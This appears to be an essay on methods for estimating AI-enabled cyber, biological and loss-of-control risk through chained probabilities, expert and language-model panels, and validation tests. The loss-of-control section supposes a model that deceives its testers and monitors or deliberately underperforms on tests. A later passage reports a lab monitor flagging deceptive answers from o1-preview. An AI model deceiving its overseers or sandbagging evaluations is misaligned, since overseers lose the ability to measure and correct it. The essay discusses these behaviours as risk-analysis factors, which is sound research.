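Fixing the benchmark level removes part of the dependence between steps. Every answer for a given level assumes the same AI, so uncertainty about the AI's ability no longer connects the steps. For the AI's ability, the benchmark therefore works like a shared-cause node. The attacker's skill and the victim's defences can still connect the steps, because the scenario fixes them only roughly. Small firms, for example, vary in how careful they are, and so do banks. The methodology paper suggests adding a node for a shared cause such as the attacker's skill, but the cyber models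 don't include one.

A benchmark can also become obsolete quickly. When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, it put the best AI's score at 55% of the Cybench tasks. By July 2026 the figure was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, who reject Cybench as an indicator because it no longer separates the leading models. Within a year, an AI could solve nearly all of Cybench, which had been a hypothetical case for the experts.

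Anterola and colleagues rely instead on a test network in which an AI attempts a complete 32-step attack. No model from before 2026 finished it. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 tries and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Such a test measures the joint probability directly, so nobody has to estimate conditional probabilities and multiply them. But two successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and the AI always starts from the same entry point. Experts would still have to judge how success in a test network translates to real firms.

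### Language models in place of experts

The human panel covered only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The models' damage estimates for the AI of late 2025 were above the no-AI baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

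They also ran the language model on the ransomware scenario, where they could compare its estimates with the human panel's. Its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human panel estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times the model's estimate.

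Answers that look close can lead to such different totals because the estimates are multiplied together. Six probabilities that are each 6% too low make a product 31% too low. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage are each half the human figure, the total falls to an eighth, and if each is 70% lower, it falls to a thirty-seventh. Two panels can therefore agree closely on the probabilities and still differ widely on the expected damage.

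In two of the nine scenarios, the language model's answers implied that AI would reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The model argued that AI tools might slow down or mislead a skilled attacker, and it also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. For quantities, the researchers fitted a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 100 with a most likely value of 5, so its mean is about 20. If the model's most likely value is 6, with a range from 3 to 9, its mean is 6. The most likely value has risen, but the mean has fallen by 70%. An analyst who sees estimated risk fall as AI improves should check the ranges before looking for a real-world explanation.

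Lorenz and Fritz tested language models more thoroughly. In their version, models play all the roles, including the mediator, which summarises the answers between rounds. They first tested panels on questions with checkable answers, hiding one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and having a panel estimate it from the other agents' scores and descriptions. Across three benchmarks, estimates by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average errors were about 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average score.

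The accuracy of the estimates came mostly from knowing which agent was which. Without names and descriptions, the correlations on two of the benchmarks turned negative. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores has the same effect, because leaving out a high scorer lowers that average. With the names, a typical explanation placed the hidden agent between a weaker and a stronger one. This is a real but limited skill. On one benchmark, the largest miscalibration came when the hidden agent was better than all the others, so there was no stronger agent to compare it with. Most estimates of how much future AI will help criminals also lack a stronger system for comparison.

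The panellists' ranges were less reliable than their best guesses. They contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Feeding such ranges into a simulation will probably produce a range for the total that is too narrow.

Comparisons with human panels are harder to interpret because the humans may be wrong. On the pilot's malware question, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from group A's by 5.0 points on average, much less than group B's did. But in SaferAI's own experiments, its language model's estimates tended to agree with those of the more cautious human experts. When two human groups disagree, a model's estimates will almost always resemble those of one group.

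On the ransomware scenario, Lorenz and Fritz's panels also tracked the human probabilities well but diverged on the counts. The table gives the median answers after discussion for an AI that can solve the hardest benchmark task. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Panel | Criminal groups | Attempts per group each year | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
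| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The two language models' estimates differ by a factor of about 19, although their written reasons include the same limits on crime, such as law enforcement. The estimates evidently assume different levels for those limits. Lorenz and Fritz tried to classify the reasons, but this could not explain the gap.

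In this scenario, estimates varied more between models than between personas on the same model. Different personas on the same model were 2.4 points apart before discussion and 0.5 points apart afterwards, while the same persona on different models was 4.8 points apart before and 4.4 afterwards. Agreement among five personas on one model is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is, and should not be treated as agreement among five experts. Analysts who want variety should use several models and keep the answers given before discussion.

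The strongest argument for language-model panels is that they are quick and cheap to repeat. A run of the whole ransomware scenario took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 or $76 with Opus 4.1, while a human panel can take a month of part-time work. An analyst can change one sentence in a question and see how the answers change, which is how Lorenz and Fritz found a fault in the ransomware study.

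### The ransom that models averaged twice

One of the ten factors was the size of the ransom. The information sheet said that 30% of victims pay and that their average payment is $550,000. The researchers wanted to know how AI would change the $550,000, which is conditional on the victim paying. But the question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. Taken literally, that includes victims who pay nothing, so the average is 0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000.

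The human experts answered with the conditional amount. In each language-model panel, four of the five members started from $165,000 instead. The risk model already includes the 30% payment rate as a separate factor, so their answer would apply it twice and lower the expected ransom per successful attack from $165,000 to about $50,000.

Lorenz and Fritz asked the question again, now stating that the amount was conditional on payment. The table shows the median answers before discussion, in thousands of dollars.

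| Panel | Least capable AI | Most capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, original question | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, restated question | 575 | 700 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, original question | 175 | 575 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, restated question | 575 | 1,000 |
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |

The restatement removed nearly all of the difference between GPT-5.1's estimates and the humans'. It also showed that Opus 4.1's estimates, which started lower than the humans', rose more steeply. These two differences partly cancelled at the highest level, which is why Opus 4.1's original answer of $575,000 looked fairly close to the humans' $750,000.

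Discussion made the misreading worse. One member of the Opus panel had understood the question as the researchers intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator's summary reported a mean of $254,000 and mentioned one unusually high estimate, this member called itself an outlier and lowered its estimate to $275,000. The GPT-5.1 panel member that had also read the question as intended kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. A lone dissenter in a human Delphi study faces the same pressure to move toward the group.

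The mistake didn't always show in the written reasons. The Opus panellists wrote about "modest increases" and never mentioned the multiplication, which Lorenz and Fritz found only in the model's record of its reasoning. Human experts leave no such record, so for a conditional amount, the analyst should have them write down the starting figure and say which cases it covers. Asking "Among victims who pay, how much do they pay on average?" would have avoided the mistake.

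### Biological and loss-of-control risks

Murray and colleagues believe their method also suits biological weapons and loss of control, since these risks involve an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. They have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. The rules for wording questions and combining answers apply to any pathway, but each pathway also needs a source for its baseline figures.

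Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the method to biological attacks and decided that there was too little evidence to produce a numerical estimate. In the cyber model, researchers can use records of past attacks to correct bad estimates of how many attacks occur, how often they succeed or how much damage they do. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that no usable records exist for any of these quantities.

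Measuring the effect of AI doesn't reduce this uncertainty. If the probability of success without AI is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and AI doubles it, the new probability is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50, still a hundredfold range. The measurements also cover only part of the chain. In Anthropic's trials, help from Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on laboratory protocols by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and that the published figures have no error ranges. Doubling a score on a written protocol may not double the chance that the work succeeds.

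The step that AI helps with matters as much as the size of the improvement. Raising an early step from 0.90 to 1 increases the total probability by only 11%, whereas raising a difficult late step from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies it by five. Anterola and colleagues find that tests of AI's biological abilities concentrate on the early steps, which depend on information, and measure little of the later ones, which depend on materials and practical skill. They also warn that an attacker can get past some stages in several ways. If a stage has three independent routes, each with a probability of 0.10, the probability of getting past it is about 0.27, so an estimate that counts only one route is too low.

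Language-model panels can't replace the missing records. Lorenz and Fritz also had them repeat a well-known survey of experts on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, with strong warming, both models estimated a rise of about 65 millimetres, while the human experts estimated 120. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. Biological and loss-of-control risks require estimates at least as far from experience.

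Loss of control has no baseline without AI, because the AI is the one that acts. Its steps probably also have more causes in common than those of a cyberattack. For example, a model that has deceived its testers is more likely than average to deceive the system that later monitors it. Anterola and colleagues do not think a pathway model is feasible yet for the related danger that AI speeds up AI research. They propose tracking the speed of progress instead, with a threshold at five times the trend for three months.

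An analyst who builds a loss-of-control pathway anyway has to be especially careful about using test scores as a common cause. If a model deliberately does badly on tests, or the testers fail to bring out its full ability, every estimate that relies on those scores will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to outweigh any other factor once risk models include it. Suppose the pathway's total probability is 0.001 if the tests are accurate and 0.05 if they understate the model's abilities, and there is a 0.20 probability that they understate them. The overall figure is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0108, almost 11 times the estimate assuming accurate tests. The reliability of the tests should therefore have its own node, and the panel should discuss it before any of the steps.

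## Testing whether the totals deserve belief

An analyst can't test an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe by waiting to see how many catastrophes occur. She can test the estimate for each stage, but small errors compound when the estimates are multiplied, so six estimates that are each 10% too low make the total 47% too low.

Banks lose their records often enough that analysts can test the total by counting losses. Suppose one analyst puts the total at 0.008, another puts it at 0.044, and they follow 100 banks for a year. The chance that three or more banks lose their records is 5% if 0.008 is right and 82% if 0.044 is right, so the count would probably show which analyst is right. They would need about 1,000 banks to test totals a tenth as large. They can't test a total for the loss of human control over AI this way, because there is only one world to observe.

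Conditional answers are harder to test, because an answer about banks with faulty agents can't be tested at a bank whose agent works. Of 1,000 banks, 200 provide a test of the second answer, 80 provide a test of the third, and 44 go through every stage. With only 100 banks, about eight would test the third answer, and the share of those eight with bad backups would typically miss the true 0.55 by 0.18. Auditors could get around this by finding banks that already have both failures and inspecting their backups, which are good or bad whether or not any damage occurs. Many stages of an AI pathway can't be inspected this way, because they don't exist until the earlier ones have happened.

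### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their answers to questions that the analyst can check, and those scores also test the panel. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, which she thinks the truth has a 5%, a 50% and a 95% chance of falling below. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true value below her lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle bands, and one above her highest. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern at least as badly by luck. If s is the share of true values in each band, p the expected share and N the number of questions, it is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

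2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

If the true values split 2, 8, 8 and 2, the expert scores 0.62. If they split 5, 5, 5 and 5, her ranges are far too narrow and she scores about 0.0001. A second score rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can do well just by giving very wide ones.

Hanea and Nane rank the kinds of question an analyst can use. The best ask for predictions in the panel's own field that can be checked soon after the session. For example, the bank's experts could predict how many of next month's backup drills will fail. Unpublished past data from the same field and predictions in a neighbouring field are reasonable substitutes, and past data from a neighbouring field are a last resort.

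The method assumes that skill on these questions carries over to questions nobody can check. Robert Clemen and other critics objected that much of the early evidence tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. In 2017, Colson and Cooke used 80% of the questions in each of 33 studies to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a combined score for calibration and narrow ranges. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, so the advantage came from narrower ranges.

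Those questions were about single quantities, but a panel that estimates a pathway also needs scored questions about dependence. Some researchers score such answers by the distance between the expert's joint probabilities and the real ones. One common measure, the Hellinger distance, is

√(1 − Σ √(p × q))

where p is the expert's probability for each combination of events and q is the real one. It runs from 0 to 1. For the bank's first two stages, an expert who assumes independence is only 0.08 from the truth, which looks excellent, yet she has halved the probability that both failures occur. For a pathway, the ratio between her conditional answers and the real figures is a better test.

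### Past cases and split panels

An analyst can also test a whole chain on past cases with the outcomes hidden. She might describe 60 banks as they stood last January and ask the experts what happened next. She has to choose the cases by their starting conditions, because if she takes them from reports of lost records, every bank on her list will have bad backups, and an expert who always gives a probability of 1 will look perfect. Famous cases don't work because experts recognise them. Language models may have read about any published case, so she has to test them on events that happened after their training data ends. Testing on past cases is the only one of these tests that checks the stages, their dependence and the total together, but it works only for harms that have already occurred.

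Random assignment can test how much the format affects experts' answers without any outcome data. The analyst randomly gives half the experts one way of dividing the pathway, or one wording of a question, and the other half a different one. The difference between the groups' answers measures the effect of the format, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

Most panels are too small for this test. Suppose experts' totals typically vary by a factor of four around the middle of the group. The analyst then needs about 63 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a format that doubles the total. If SaferAI had split the nine experts in its ransomware study, it could have reliably detected a format effect only if it changed the total by a factor of about thirteen or more.

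### Planted errors

A third way to test a panel is to insert mistakes on purpose and see whether reviewers object. Murray and colleagues changed three of the twelve probabilities in one of their cyberattack scenarios, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent the scenario to a cybersecurity expert for review.

| Step | Original | Planted | Reviewer's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
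| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

He objected to all three, each time in the right direction. But Murray and colleagues had warned him that the scenario might contain false figures, and they published his comments on these three steps only. The result means little unless we know how often he objected to the genuine figures. Objecting to three of the twelve steps at random would catch all three planted figures once in 220 tries, but objecting to nine at random would catch them 38% of the time.

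His suggestion of 60% for the first step is much nearer the original than the planted 85%, but the planted figure may still have raised it. Two of the planted figures raised the total and one lowered it, so together they multiplied it by 0.61. A reviewer who looked only at the total could easily have missed them.

Conditioning mistakes do the most damage to a chain, so the analyst should plant those. She could show reviewers the bank's third answer as 0.20, with a sensible paragraph about how often backups fail in general, or add a stage that repeats an earlier one. She should mix the altered chains with untouched ones and count false alarms as well as catches. Reviewers who do well can spot that kind of mistake, but they may still miss the same errors as the analyst, because she can't plant an error she hasn't thought of.

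### Near misses and the reactor record

Nuclear regulators also had too few accidents to estimate risk by counting them, so they studied near misses. The NRC has run its Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979. Its analysts take a real event, such as a failed pump or a loss of outside power, and calculate the probability that it would have led to reactor core damage. They count an event as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

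Suppose a bank regulator does the same. In a year it finds 200 faulty agents among 1,000 banks, and it gives each a 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 chance of leading to lost records. That makes 44 expected losses, which is correct even if luck kept the actual number lower that year. The regulator has to count each chain only once. If it also adds the 80 banks with weak checks, at 0.55 each, it adds another 44 expected losses and doubles its estimate.

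The weakness of this method is that the remaining probabilities still come from the model. An analyst who believes the stages are independent gives each faulty agent a 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 chance of ending in a loss, so she expects only 8 losses across the 200 banks. The near misses can still warn her, because she will find weak checks at 80 of the banks when she expected 40.

Reactor risk estimates can also be compared with real accidents. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic study of US reactors, put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Four years later, after US commercial reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 450 years, a core at Three Mile Island partly melted. At the study's rate, the chance of such an accident by then was about 2%. As with Trump's nomination, one event is evidence against the forecast but can't show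 how far off it was.

The first precursor study, published in 1982, used many more events. From incidents between 1969 and 1979, it estimated 1.7 to 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times the 1975 rate. The industry thought this was much too high, and a handful of events dominated the result, including Three Mile Island and a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant that burned through the cables of many safety systems at once. An AI developer who keeps records of near misses would learn about shared causes in the same way, well before there were enough accidents to correct the total.

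### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find earlier events that would help forecast a distant catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would change that estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question and later about 20 minutes on each of a shortlist of 13.

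To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much each nearer event would move the final estimate. If U is the final outcome and C the nearer event, the value of information is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new probability p and an old one q:

D(p, q) = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

They divided the result by the most that forecaster could gain from any news, which is what she would gain by learning U. For the bank, learning whether the agent is faulty changes the probability of a loss from 0.044 to either 0.22 or 0. This removes 42% of the uncertainty.

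The AI questions removed far less. Among those due by 2030, the highest-scoring one asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. It averaged 3.55%, mostly because of one forecaster who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the extinction estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That forecaster's score was 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%.

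In the one-minute round two months earlier, the same person's answers had produced a score of 1.8% for this question. Across all the 2030 questions and forecasters, the correlation between the two rounds of scores was 0.03. Haste explains some of the low correlation, and the researchers had reworded at least one question between rounds. The correlation for later dates was 0.99, but probably largely because one forecaster rated one question very highly both times.

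McCaslin and colleagues found that their 2030 questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites, which is a good reason to interview experts when looking for warning signs. But the score measures how much forecasters say they would learn, and they can consider an event informative even if it has no real connection to extinction.

Their proposed next step would test conditional answers more directly. Once the 2030 questions resolve, they would ask the same forecasters for new estimates of extinction risk and compare these with the estimates the forecasters had predicted they would give. This wouldn't require knowing the true risk of extinction. Suppose a forecaster at 1% says she would move to 5% if an event happened. If it happens and she moves to 2%, she has made 43% of the predicted change on the logarithmic scale. If she moves to 10% instead,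 she underreacted when she was only imagining the event, which is what Yudkowsky accuses forecasters of doing.

The comparison needs a control, because people also change their minds for other reasons. Seven of the superforecasters answered a follow-up survey in 2024, and two of them had roughly quadrupled their estimates of the probability of extinction since July 2023, long before any of the questions was due to resolve. One control would be a second group of forecasters who gave no conditional answers but were surveyed on the same dates, so that changes in their estimates would show the effect of other news.

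Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened part of the exercise to the public. For each of four nearer-term events, it asks for the probability of extinction by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't. The forecast in each pair whose condition isn't met will be void.

### Conditions that have come true

One shortlisted question may already have resolved on a technicality. Its title is about a "warning shot" from deceptive AI by 2030, and two of its three criteria require a costly incident or an official inquiry. The third requires only that a leading lab publicly report deceptive behaviour by one of its most advanced systems. OpenAI arguably did so in 2024, when it wrote in its safety report on o1-preview that a monitor had flagged just under 1% of the model's answers as deceptive. The superforecasters had put the chance of a "yes" at 32%, and on average said that a "yes" would roughly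 triple their estimates of the chance of extinction. It would be unfair to hold them to that increase, since they were probably imagining something worse.

A question about biological risk offers a cleaner test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. This rose to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model could already do it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Institute planned to go back to the same experts and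 ask whether their view of the risk had risen as they said it would, according to a TIME story carried by Wish Pittsburgh.

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed forecasters before and after a laboratory trial, as described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Forecasters predicted what share of participants would complete three core laboratory tasks, and how the results would affect biological risk. The median forecasts were 12% for people with only the internet and 27% for people who also had AI. The actual figures were 7% and 5%. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimated probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028.

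The revisions went in the sensible direction. To judge whether they went far enough, an analyst should compare each person's revision with the one that person had said they would make after such a result. A group's median can match its forecast even when some members revise more than they said they would and others less. The trial also complicates the planned survey of virology experts. AI passed the written test earlier than those experts expected but helped less in the laboratory than forecasters expected, so an expert who has heard both results might reasonably stay at 0.3%.

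So far, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has been little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, in which 38 of 172 questions had resolved. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but participants' accuracy across all 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. One reason may be that the best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too little variation in skill for a correlation to show up clearly.

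Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Any test of a chained estimate should include rules like these, since an elaborate elicitation that can't beat them isn't worth the effort.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

SaferAI's 2025 cyber models estimate observable damage, so the surge in attacks in autumn 2026 looks like a chance to check them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had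 risen at least sevenfold.

The human panel in the ransomware study had expected about six times as many attempted attacks if criminals had an AI that could solve the hardest benchmark task. That ratio is similar to the one from the Japanese reports, but those reports cover breaches of many kinds, while the panel was asked about ransomware attacks on small firms. One break-in at a shared supplier can produce dozens of reports, and firms may report more when breaches are in the news. Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has established how many. Criminals were already using AI in the spring, so the spring figure isn't a baseline without AI.

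A rise in the total also can't show which factor estimates were right. An eightfold rise in successful attacks could come from eight times as many attempts, or from twice as many groups each making twice as many attempts with twice the success rate. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. This suggests that the number of attempts rose more than the chance of beating a well-defended target. It weakly supports estimating these factors separately, as the models do, but doesn't support any particular figure.

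One of Murray and colleagues' models gives a more specific sign to look for. It covers attackers in the middle of a five-level skill scale, and predicts a substantial rise in double-extortion ransomware attacks per group once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals lock the victim's data and also threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues expected security firms to be able to see the rise. To check this, a firm would need to count such attacks per group before and after AI reached that level, using the same definition throughout.

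Even then, AI, the attacks and companies' defences would all be changing at once. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the abilities of the best open models as well as the best closed ones, which matters here because the British agency reported attackers using cheap open models and illicitly resold access. They also hope to register predictions before controlled trials of cyber tasks with and without AI. These trials would isolate AI's effect on a stage, while attack records would be used to test the estimates of the number of attempts and the damage.

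The yearly damage alone is a poor test of the model. A minority of very high results pulls up the human panel's average, so actual damage would usually fall below that average even if the model were right. But if the model predicted a tenfold rise and consistent records showed none, that would be strong evidence against it.

### A study that could fail

A validation study needs many short chains that resolve within a year. Researchers could follow newly published software flaws and ask whether attack code appears, whether criminals use it, and whether a large company reports a breach. They could also follow bills through a legislature, or drug trials from completion to an application for approval. They would select the chains before any stage occurred, write criteria that an outsider could apply, and randomly assign forecasters to four groups.

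| Group | What its members estimate |
|---|---|
| Whole | The total, directly |
| Three stages | Each stage, given all the earlier ones |
| Six stages | The same pathway, with each stage split in two |
| Three stages with notes | As for three stages, after writing down what the earlier stages reveal |

A fifth set of forecasts would come from past frequencies alone. The three-stage group would also give marginal probabilities after finishing its chains, so the researchers could see what multiplying those would have produced.

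The number of chains matters more than the number of forecasters, because a thousand opinions about one event still produce one outcome. Suppose a group's totals average 5% but 10% of the chains actually run to the end. The researchers need about 185 independent chains for an 80% chance of detecting this. Chains in the same field share causes, so they count for less. With m chains per field and a correlation of r between their outcomes, n chains are worth

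n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With a correlation of 0.05 between chains in the same field, 300 chains, ten from each of 30 fields, provide about as much information as 207 independent chains. If five people in every group answer each chain and each person answers 20, the study needs 75 people per group, or 300 in all.

If half the chains pass the first stage and 45% of the survivors pass each later one, 150 chains will test the second answer, about 68 will test the third, and about 30 will run to the end. The researchers should publish their criteria for failure before anyone answers. Reasonable ones would be:

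1. The format drives the answer. The typical six-stage total is less than half the typical three-stage total for the same chains. The researchers would know this as soon as the answers were in.
2. The totals are wrong. If the three-stage totals imply 15 completed chains, the method fails if 6 or fewer run to the end, or 24 or more.
3. The conditioning is wrong. The average answer for the third stage differs by more than 12 percentage points from how often that stage happened in the chains that reached it.
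4. Dividing doesn't help. The three-stage forecasts are no more accurate than the direct ones or the past frequencies.

For the fourth test, the researchers should score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, because the Brier score is too insensitive to small probabilities. A pilot with 50 chains would show how much these scores vary and whether 300 chains are enough to separate the groups. The researchers should also run a separate comparison for the notes, because panels can drop them if they don't bring the third answer closer to the truth.

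If a method passed, its totals of a few per cent over a year would deserve some trust. Testing smaller totals would take far more chains. Learning whether forecasts of 1 in 1,000 should have been 1 in 500 would take about 10,000 independent chains. Insurers and security firms may hold records on that scale, but human panels couldn't answer so many questions. Language models could answer them all, and human experts could answer a random sample of the same chains for comparison.
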